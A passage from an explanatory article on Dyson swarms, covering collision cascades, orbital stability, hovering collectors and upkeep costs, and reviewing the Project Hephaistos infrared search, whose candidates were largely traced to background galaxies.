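A collector moving at 30 kilometres per second carries 450 megajoules of kinetic energy per kilogram. Lacki assumes that shattering a collector takes 0.1 megajoules per kilogram, about two and a half times the usual estimate for today's satellites. A fragment hitting at 30 kilometres per second could therefore destroy a collector 4,500 times its mass.

Most fragments from the first collisions are too small even for that, but they still do great damage. In Lacki's model, a grain that hits a collector at this speed knocks out more than 400 times its own mass. Some of these pieces are large enough to shatter other collectors, which produces more fragments. This chain reaction, called a collisional cascade, destroys the swarm about 25 times faster than collisions between whole collectors would, and takes 2.3 days at 1 au.

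The table applies Lacki's formulas to four unguided swarms on random orbits, including the partial swarm that Peters proposed to keep the Earth habitable.

| Swarm | Average wait for a collision, per collector | Time for a cascade to destroy the swarm |
|---|---|---|
| Complete, at 0.39 au | 14 days | 6 hours |
| Complete, at 1 au | 58 days | 2.3 days |
| Peters's swarm, 22% covered, at 2.13 au | 2.2 years | 2 months |
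| 1% covered, at 1 au | 16 years | 8 months |

The cascade times are rough because the model uses the same strength for every piece and the same speed for every collision. Tougher materials would slow the cascade but not prevent it. Lacki estimates that even the strongest material that chemical bonds allow would start to break up in collisions at around 11 kilometres per second, well below the orbital speed at 1 au.

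These figures apply only to a swarm that nobody is steering. In *Dust to Dust*, Lacki (2026) wanted to know how long a swarm would outlast its builders, and so assumed that its guidance had failed. Lacki points out that satellites around the Earth already use propellant to dodge one another.

### Orbits that do not cross

Builders who expected guidance to fail could at least choose safer orbits. Lacki suggests narrow circular belts, each a little farther from the star and a little more tilted than the last. Collectors in the same belt would follow one another round, and those in neighbouring belts would move almost in parallel, so if a few strayed, they would hit their neighbours slowly. Most collisions below about 0.3 kilometres per second, a hundredth of orbital speed, would not shatter the collectors.

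The drawback is wasted space. Two belts at the same distance would cross, so each belt needs a thin spherical layer of its own, most of which stays empty. The belts have to be crowded to make up for it. Once they start to merge, crowding cancels the benefit of lower speeds, and collisions become about as frequent as on random orbits. If the builders added more belts than there was room for, collectors would have to pass through gaps in other belts at exactly the right moment, which would take constant steering.

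Gentle collisions can also lead to violent ones. When two collectors bounce off each other, both change course slightly and may stray into belts with different tilts, where the next collision is faster. Lacki argues that this process could destroy an entire swarm after perhaps a few tens of collision times. Wide gaps between belts would limit the spread of collisions. Another suggestion is to cover the collectors in hooks, like Velcro, so that they stick together when they touch, but each pair that stuck would leave a gap elsewhere.

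### What slowly pushes collectors off course?

Even perfectly arranged belts would not stay that way, because planets and sunlight gradually change their orbits.

Averaged over many orbits, a planet's pull on a collector is like that of a ring of the same mass lying along the planet's orbit. If the collector's orbit is tilted by more than about 39 degrees to that ring, its circular orbit slowly stretches into a long ellipse while the tilt decreases, and then the process reverses. This Lidov–Kozai effect is dangerous because a collector on a stretched orbit crosses the orbits of many others at high speed. More than three-quarters of randomly tilted orbits exceed the threshold.

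Builders could avoid the effect by leaving out the steeper orbits. The remaining belts could still catch up to 63 percent of the Sun's light, with gaps only around the poles, and the loss would lower K by just 0.02. Because Jupiter's own orbit is slightly oval, its pull would still stretch even the flatter orbits at 1 au by about 1 percent, close to the point where collisions become destructive.

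Sunlight matters more for thin collectors. At 0.1 kilograms per square metre, the weight of Binder's film, light pressure cancels about 0.8 percent of the Sun's gravity, so the film orbits slightly more slowly than a heavy object would. A film 1 percent heavier than its neighbour, on the same circular orbit at 1 au, would travel about a metre per second faster and pull about 36,000 kilometres ahead each year. Differences in tilt or wear would also separate collectors.

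The heat that collectors give off also pushes them, though more subtly. Each part of a rotating object's surface is hottest a little after it has faced the Sun, just as afternoons on Earth are warmer than noon. The object therefore radiates more heat to one side, and the recoil gradually changes its orbit. The strength of this Yarkovsky effect depends on how evenly a collector spreads its heat. In Lacki's worst case, a thin plate at 1 au that conducts heat like iron would take 1.5 million years or more to drift. Rock conducts heat about a hundredth as well, so a rocky plate could drift in tens of thousands of years.

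| Disturbance at 1 au | Approximate timescale |
|---|---|
| Light pressure on a film of 0.1 kg per square metre | At least 20 years |
| Jupiter's gravity | 150,000 years |
| Venus's gravity | 780,000 years |
| Yarkovsky effect on a thin metal plate | At least 1.5 million years |
| Saturn's gravity | 3 million years |
| Gravity of a complete swarm of the same film | 70 million years |

The 20-year figure assumes that all the light pressure pushes the film sideways, so the real drift would usually be slower. But much smaller changes can make neighbouring belts overlap. In a dense swarm, which might have millions of belts, stretching their orbits by a millionth could be enough.

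Moving the swarm closer to its star would help with some of these problems and worsen others. Between about 0.04 and 0.2 au, an effect of general relativity suppresses the Lidov–Kozai cycles. But the light there is at least 25 times as strong as at 1 au, and collisions would happen at more than twice the speed.

### Steering, clearing and repair

Sunlight can disturb a collector's orbit, but a collector that tilts like a sail can also use light pressure to correct its orbit without propellant. At 1 au, a film of 0.1 kilograms per square metre could gain up to 1.4 kilometres per second a year this way. Correcting an orbit that had stretched by 1 percent takes about 0.3 kilometres per second, or less than three months of full thrust. Jupiter's disturbances take tens of thousands of years to build up, so steering would reduce a working collector's power only slightly.

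A heavier collector, with a tonne of material behind each square metre, would need about 2,000 years of full light pressure to make the same correction. Lacki suggests that collectors could also catch passing neighbours with tethers and fling each other onto better courses.

A collector that fails can no longer steer. If each collector covered a square kilometre and lasted ten years, nearly 900 million would fail every second in a complete swarm. The working collectors would have to avoid the failed ones until robots removed them, and the robots would need to be as numerous and reliable as the rest of the swarm.

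A civilisation could remove the planets that disturb its swarm. Lacki estimates that taking the Earth apart would use a few days of the Sun's output, and that throwing Jupiter out of the solar system would use decades of it. Removing a companion star would take many thousands of years, and the star would keep disturbing the swarm during that time. Clearing the planets would not solve the problems of light pressure or failed collectors, and steering against Jupiter's pull would probably take far less energy than removing Jupiter. Removing planets makes more sense if the builders want the swarm to survive without them.

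Machines could repair the swarm by gathering wreckage and turning it into new collectors. Light pressure would blow the finest dust out of the solar system, so the builders would have to keep mining to replace it. Lacki also suggests that self-copying repair machines might evolve to consume raw material instead of maintaining the swarm.

### Collectors that hover

Collisions are so destructive because orbiting collectors move fast. A light enough collector does not need to orbit, because light pressure can hold it up against the star's gravity. Around the Sun, a black sheet can hover if it weighs about 0.8 grams per square metre, and a perfect mirror can hover at about 1.5.

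A single hovering sheet has the same weakness as a solid shell. Gravity and light pressure both weaken with the square of the distance, so they balance everywhere, and a nudged sheet keeps drifting. McInnes (2026), in *Stellar engines and Dyson bubbles can be stable*, shows that a dense cloud of such sheets can hold itself in place because the sheets dim the light for those behind them. The acceleration of a sheet at distance r from the star is

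a = (GM/r²) × (βe^(−μr) − 1)

where M is the star's mass, β is the ratio of light pressure to gravity without any dimming, and μ measures how quickly the cloud blocks light. The two forces now balance at only one distance. A sheet that drifts outwards receives less light and falls back, while one that drifts inwards receives more and rises. The cloud's own gravity makes it more stable still.

The cloud would also adjust as its star aged. Lacki had calculated that the Sun's gradual brightening would push separate hovering sheets out of the solar system in about 100,000 years, but in McInnes's model a dense cloud only settles a little farther out.

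These results hold for small nudges to an evenly spread cloud whose sheets keep facing the star. Light scattered inside the cloud could destabilise its outer edge, and Lacki warns that sheets might lose their balance if they tilted or became less reflective. McInnes notes that perfectly black collectors could not become less reflective, since they reflect no light.

Weight is a more serious obstacle. Binder's film is about 125 times too heavy to hover, and even a film like a present-day solar sail, at 5 grams per square metre, is six times too heavy. Sheets in the dim outer part of the cloud must be lighter still. Where the cloud has already blocked 95 percent of the light, a black sheet could weigh only 0.04 grams per square metre, the same as a layer of aluminium 15 nanometres thick. That leaves no weight to spare for wiring or for equipment to transmit power.

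McInnes also describes a single giant mirror that could hover in a stable position. Almost all of its mass would be in a ring around the rim, and it would have to stay more than 0.71 times its own radius from the star. McInnes says that it could intercept a third of the star's energy, but a disc at that distance would intercept only about 21 percent. The calculation treats the mirror as rigid and assumes that spin keeps it pointing the right way.

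A compromise is to let collectors orbit while light pressure holds their orbits above or below the star. The orbits could then lie in parallel planes, like lines of latitude on a globe, and never cross. McInnes suggests these displaced orbits to reduce collisions. Orbits near the poles would need light pressure comparable to gravity, so they too would require extremely lightweight collectors.

### How much would upkeep cost?

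A swarm that avoided collisions would still wear out, because small meteoroids would chip its surfaces and radiation would damage its electronics. If collectors last N years, the builders must replace 1/N of them each year. If a collector takes T years to produce the energy needed to build one, replacement uses T/N of the swarm's output.

Nobody knows how long a collector would last in a swarm. Suppose it lasts 10 years and has a payback time of 1.6 years, the figure for today's solar power supply on the Earth. Each year the builders replace a tenth of the swarm, at a cost of 0.1 × 1.6, or 16 percent of its output. If they spend a share s of the output on new collectors, the swarm grows each year by

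s/T − 1/N

| Share of output spent on collectors | Change per year | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | −3.75% | Halves in 18 years |
| 16% | 0 | Stays the same size |
| 20% | +2.5% | Doubles in 28 years |
| 50% | +21% | Doubles in 3.3 years |
| 100% | +52.5% | Doubles in 1.3 years |

Growth stops when replacement uses everything the builders are willing to spend.

As a swarm grew, upkeep would take a larger share of its output, because crowding would cause more collisions and shorten the life of every collector. With the same payback time and no steering, a swarm on random orbits at 1 au would stop growing at a covering fraction of about 8 percent, even if its builders reinvested all its output and collision fragments did no harm. At full coverage, the average collector would last 58 days and return only a tenth of the energy it took to make. Even Binder's ten-day payback time would be too long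 once a cascade began, since the swarm would be gone in 2.3 days.

Replacement also takes material. Without recycling, maintaining a complete swarm of Binder's film at 1 au would exhaust Mercury within a few centuries. If the builders replaced a tenth of the swarm each year and recovered 99 percent of the old material, the rest of Mercury could make up the losses for about 11,000 years. To keep the swarm going for a million years, they would need to recover about 99.99 percent.

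## What do searches for other civilisations' swarms show?

Astronomers have not found a swarm around any star. A search of about five million stars produced seven candidates in 2024. Follow-up observations have traced the infrared light from three to background galaxies, and other galaxies probably explain several more. If all seven are false, at most about one star in 1.5 million has a swarm that this search could have detected. That would still allow tens of thousands of swarms in our galaxy.

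### What a swarm would look like

A swarm dims its star in visible light and brightens it in the infrared, because the energy it absorbs has to leave as heat. If a swarm at 300 kelvins catches 1 percent of the light of a Sun-like star, the star's visible light falls by only 1 percent, which is easy to miss. But at a wavelength of 12 micrometres, near the peak of the swarm's heat emission, the star and swarm together are about seven times as bright as the star alone. Astronomers therefore look for stars that seem normal in visible light but are much too bright in the infrared.

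The test works whatever the builders use the energy for, as long as they use it near the star. A swarm that beamed its power away would give off much less heat and be harder to find.

Dust also absorbs starlight and glows in the infrared, so it can look like a swarm. Young stars often have dusty discs, and collisions between planets can surround an older star with dust. A dusty galaxy behind a star can produce the same effect.

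### Seven candidates among five million stars

Project Hephaistos, led by Uppsala University in Sweden, combined data from three surveys. The Gaia satellite provided each star's visible brightness and distance, and the 2MASS survey provided its brightness in the near infrared. The WISE satellite covered longer wavelengths, including 12 and 22 micrometres. The team compared about five million stars within 1,000 light years with models of stars that have partial swarms, and discarded those that showed signs of youth. In 2024 Matías Suazo and colleagues reported the seven stars that remained.

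Knowing the distances helped the team reject quasars, which are galaxies with very bright, active black holes and can look like stars. But the team acknowledged that a quasar could still lie behind a real star, according to Centauri Dreams' *Project Hephaistos and the Hunt for Astroengineering* (2024).

All seven candidates are M dwarfs, which are small and red and make up most of the galaxy's stars. Korn, Suazo and colleagues (2026) studied them in *Project Hephaistos*, along with three weaker candidates that had failed the original test of signal strength. All ten have the masses and sizes of ordinary mature M dwarfs. Spectra of five showed no sign of gas falling onto a young star. Young, dusty discs were therefore unlikely to be the source of the extra infrared light, which remained unexplained.

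### What the Webb telescope found

The James Webb Space Telescope observed two of the candidates, D and E, in 2025. In *Project Hephaistos*, Zackrisson, Bik and colleagues (2026) found a galaxy about one arcsecond (1/3,600 of a degree) from each star. WISE blurs together objects less than about 6 arcseconds apart at 12 micrometres and 12 arcseconds apart at 22 micrometres, so it had recorded each star-galaxy pair as a single object.

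In Webb's images of candidate D, the main source of light changes from the star to a galaxy at longer wavelengths. The star provides about 80 percent of the light at 5.6 micrometres, 10 percent at 10 micrometres and 2 percent at 15 micrometres.

The second source cannot be a swarm around the star. A swarm at about 180 kelvins, the temperature that fitted the earlier data, would lie within 1 au of such a dim star. From Earth it would look less than 0.01 arcseconds wide, far too small for Webb to separate from the star. The spectra also show that both sources are billions of light years away. The one behind D resembles a hot dust-obscured galaxy, in which dust hides an active black hole and glows in the infrared. The one behind E is a dusty galaxy rapidly forming stars.

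Suazo and colleagues had thought that background galaxies could explain only a few of the candidates. They put the chance of a suitable galaxy lying within 3.25 arcseconds of a star at 1.2 in 100,000, which gives two or three cases among the 200,000 stars that WISE detected at both 12 and 22 micrometres. But Zackrisson and colleagues point out that some of those stars may have been bright enough for WISE to detect only because a galaxy was adding to their light. Applying the same odds to all five million stars gives about 60 cases, which is an overestimate because the search would have rejected stars whose background galaxies also showed up at shorter wavelengths.

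A better estimate would count only galaxies that are bright in the infrared and almost invisible otherwise. Circles with a radius of 3.25 arcseconds around five million stars cover about 13 square degrees of sky, so seven chance alignments would require roughly one such galaxy in every two square degrees. Known hot dust-obscured galaxies are about 16 times rarer than that, but the catalogues include only the brighter ones. Fainter ones could easily be ten times as common, and Zackrisson and colleagues consider it entirely possible that such galaxies explain all seven candidates.

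### Which candidates remain?

In *Archival Diagnostics for Potential Background Contaminants of Project Hephaistos Dyson Sphere Candidates*, Ren, Garrett and colleagues (2026) checked older images and radio surveys for galaxies near the other stars. The table combines their results with Webb's and with the swarm models that fitted the original data best. H, I and J are the three weaker candidates.

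| Candidate | Best-fitting swarm | Result of follow-up |
|---|---|---|
| A | 138 K, 8% of starlight | Radio source almost directly behind the star, probably a galaxy |
| B | 275 K, 7% | Strong evidence of a galaxy about 3 arcseconds away |
| C | 187 K, 14% | Strong evidence of a galaxy 3.5 arcseconds away |
| D | 178 K, 16% | Background galaxy confirmed by Webb |
| E | 180 K, 8% | Background galaxy confirmed by Webb |
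| F | 176 K, 17% | No clear contaminant |
| G | 100 K, 13% | Background galaxy confirmed by radio telescopes |
| H | 130 K, 10% | Ambiguous: possible galaxy nearby |
| I | 99 K, 15% | No clear contaminant |
| J | 114 K, 6% | Ambiguous: two possible sources nearby |

Candidate F is therefore the only one of the original seven without a likely explanation. This is weak evidence for a swarm, because the same checks had found no clear contaminant for D or E, which now have likely explanations. The lack of a radio source near F is also weak evidence, because Ren and colleagues found radio emission from only 12 of 144 known hot dust-obscured galaxies. Webb's observing programme includes candidate A but not candidates F or I.

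Sharper surveys would prevent many of these false alarms. Two proposed space telescopes could map large areas of the sky in the 2030s, PRIMA with a resolution of about 5 arcseconds and GREX-PLUS with 1 to 2 arcseconds, though the two would observe at different wavelengths.

### How common could swarms still be?

If a search of N stars finds no swarms, that suggests that fewer than about 3/N of stars have one. If the true share were 3/N, the search would find three swarms on average and would have only a 5 percent chance of finding none. *Micron-Scale Technosignatures* (Pinault, Lacki and colleagues, 2026) gives a limit for Project Hephaistos of 6.7 × 10^-7, or one star in 1.5 million, if all seven candidates are false. In a galaxy of 100 billion stars, that allows up to 67,000 swarms.

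This limit covers only swarms the search could have detected. A small swarm around a dim or distant star might have been too faint for WISE. The search also treated changes in brightness as a sign that a star was young, but Korn told Universe Today that orbiting collectors could make a star's brightness vary (Dorminey (2026), in *NASA’s Webb Telescope Rules Out Two New Dyson Sphere Candidates*), so the search might have discarded a real swarm.

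Other searches look for civilisations that have built swarms around many of the stars in a galaxy. *WISE/CatWISE Constraints on Dysonian Waste-Heat Technosignatures in Nearby Galaxies* (Huang, Tao and Zhang, 2026) sets limits for 19,617 galaxies by treating all their light at 12 and 22 micrometres as possible waste heat. For a galaxy as bright as the Milky Way, the typical upper limit on waste heat from swarms between 150 and 600 kelvins is 1.7 to 2.9 percent of the starlight.

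Curtis, working with Wright and colleagues, criticised this method because it cannot distinguish between waste heat and dust. It also leaves out galaxies whose infrared colours suggest active black holes or rapid star formation, though a galaxy full of swarms might have the same colours. Huang and colleagues had found that including those galaxies barely changed their limits on how common such civilisations are.

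In August 2026, Curtis's team published a search of 129 galaxies, in which they modelled the stars, gas, dust and black hole in each one. A swarm must remove as much starlight as it adds in heat, so the team could use the model to check for both at once. They tested this by adding artificial swarms to the data. In galaxies with little star formation, they could recognise swarms that caught at least 4 or 5 percent of the starlight. None of the real galaxies showed signs of swarms. The typical upper limit for those with little star formation was below 0.3 percent of the starlight, though that figure depends more on the model being right.

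| Search | Sample | Swarm temperature | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project Hephaistos | 5 million stars | About 100–600 K | 1 star in 1.5 million with a detectable swarm |
| Huang and colleagues | 19,617 galaxies | 300 K | 1 galaxy in 6,200 using at least 21% as much starlight as the Milky Way produces |
| Wright and colleagues | 129 galaxies | Above about 100 K | 1 galaxy in 38 using 25% of its starlight |

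The limits for galaxies do little to rule out individual type II civilisations. Even 0.3 percent of the Milky Way's starlight equals the output of about 90 million Suns, so a galaxy could contain millions of complete swarms without exceeding that share.

### Looking for wreckage on the Moon

Infrared searches can find only swarms that existed when the light left their stars. Pinault and colleagues propose looking for the remains of older ones in lunar soil. When collisions grind a swarm to dust, starlight can push the finest grains out of the system. Heat-resistant grains about 0.3 micrometres in radius could drift thousands of light years over 100 million to a billion years. A small fraction might reach the Moon slowly enough to survive the impact. The Moon has collected dust for about four billion years and has no weather to destroy it.

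Researchers would use image-recognition software to pick out unusual grains, then analyse them in a laboratory. Finding no artificial grains in a cubic metre of soil would show that Sun-like stars typically release no more than about 0.1 Earth masses of durable artificial dust over the galaxy's history. A cubic metre weighs roughly 1.5 tonnes, about four times as much as all the samples the Apollo astronauts brought back.

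That limit is too weak to exclude thin swarms. A tenth of the Earth's mass would make about 20 complete swarms of Binder's film at 1 au, so every Sun-like star could have had such a swarm without exceeding the limit. The test is better at detecting heavy swarms, or swarms whose builders replaced worn-out collectors for centuries and let the debris escape. An artificial grain would be a major discovery, but it might have come from a spacecraft instead of a swarm.

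### Why might there be none to find?

The absence of confirmed swarms has at least five possible explanations, and each corresponds to one factor in a simple formula. Let c be the share of stars that produce an advanced civilisation, d the share of those civilisations that want a star's whole output, and a the share of those that are able to build a swarm. Let w be the share of swarms warm enough to detect, and L the number of years an average swarm lasts. If swarms appeared at random times over the past 10 billion years, the limit from Project Hephaistos means that

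c × d × a × w × L/10^10 ≤ 6.7 × 10^-7

The search limits only the product of the five factors, so any of them could explain the result. If every star once had a warm swarm, the average swarm must have lasted less than 6,700 years. Such a short lifetime is plausible if swarms usually lose their guidance, since collisions could then destroy a dense swarm within days. If swarms last a billion years, at most one star in 150,000 has ever had a warm one.

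How much we can learn from this about practical limits depends on what we believed beforehand. If you expected one star in 100,000 to have a detectable swarm today, the search should have found about 50, so at least one of your assumptions is wrong, possibly the one about how hard swarms are to build. But if you thought that fewer than one star in ten million ever produces a civilisation, you would have expected no detections even if swarms were easy to build.

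The galaxy searches are more informative if civilisations spread between stars, because a single one could then fill its galaxy with swarms. Michael Hart and Frank Tipler used a similar argument about interstellar travel to conclude that we are alone. Vidal, Fields and colleagues (2026), in *The Search for Technosignatures*, calculate that a civilisation travelling at a tenth of the speed of light could have crossed the galaxy 4,500 times since the Earth formed. They still reject Hart and Tipler's conclusion, because nobody has searched thoroughly for probes or other traces of visitors. Searches for galaxies full of warm swarms are more complete, but finding none could mean either that such civilisations are absent or that they stay near home.

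### What evidence would separate the explanations?

**Cold swarms.** A swarm at 12 kelvins would radiate mostly at around 240 micrometres and be invisible to WISE. In 2016 Lacki looked for entire galaxies enclosed at temperatures just above that of empty space, and found none among about three million. That search would have missed cold swarms around individual stars. Garrett suggests re-examining far-infrared and submillimetre surveys of dust around nearby stars, which could reveal cold swarms radiating about 10^20 watts, less than a millionth of the Sun's output. Large panels emit long wavelengths more efficiently than small dust grains, which would help astronomers tell the two apart. If deep searches at these wavelengths also found nothing, cold swarms would become a much less likely explanation.

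**Short-lived swarms.** Artificial grains in lunar soil would support the explanation that swarms are short-lived, especially if the grains came from many different stars. Their absence would count against heavy, short-lived swarms but not thin ones.

Searches may have found no swarms because civilisations are rare. Radio signals, or industrial pollution in another planet's atmosphere, could reveal civilisations that have no swarm. Finding many would show that rarity is not the main explanation, but finding none would support it only if the searches could have detected a civilisation like ours.

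Low demand and practical limits are the hardest explanations to separate, because both predict that civilisations have small swarms or none. If small swarms are found, their sizes might help. Swarms limited by upkeep or materials should tend to stop at similar sizes around similar stars, whereas sizes that depended on the builders' wishes could vary widely. Humanity can also investigate practical limits without finding other civilisations, by testing whether factories in space can mine their own materials, make their own electronics and produce working copies of themselves.
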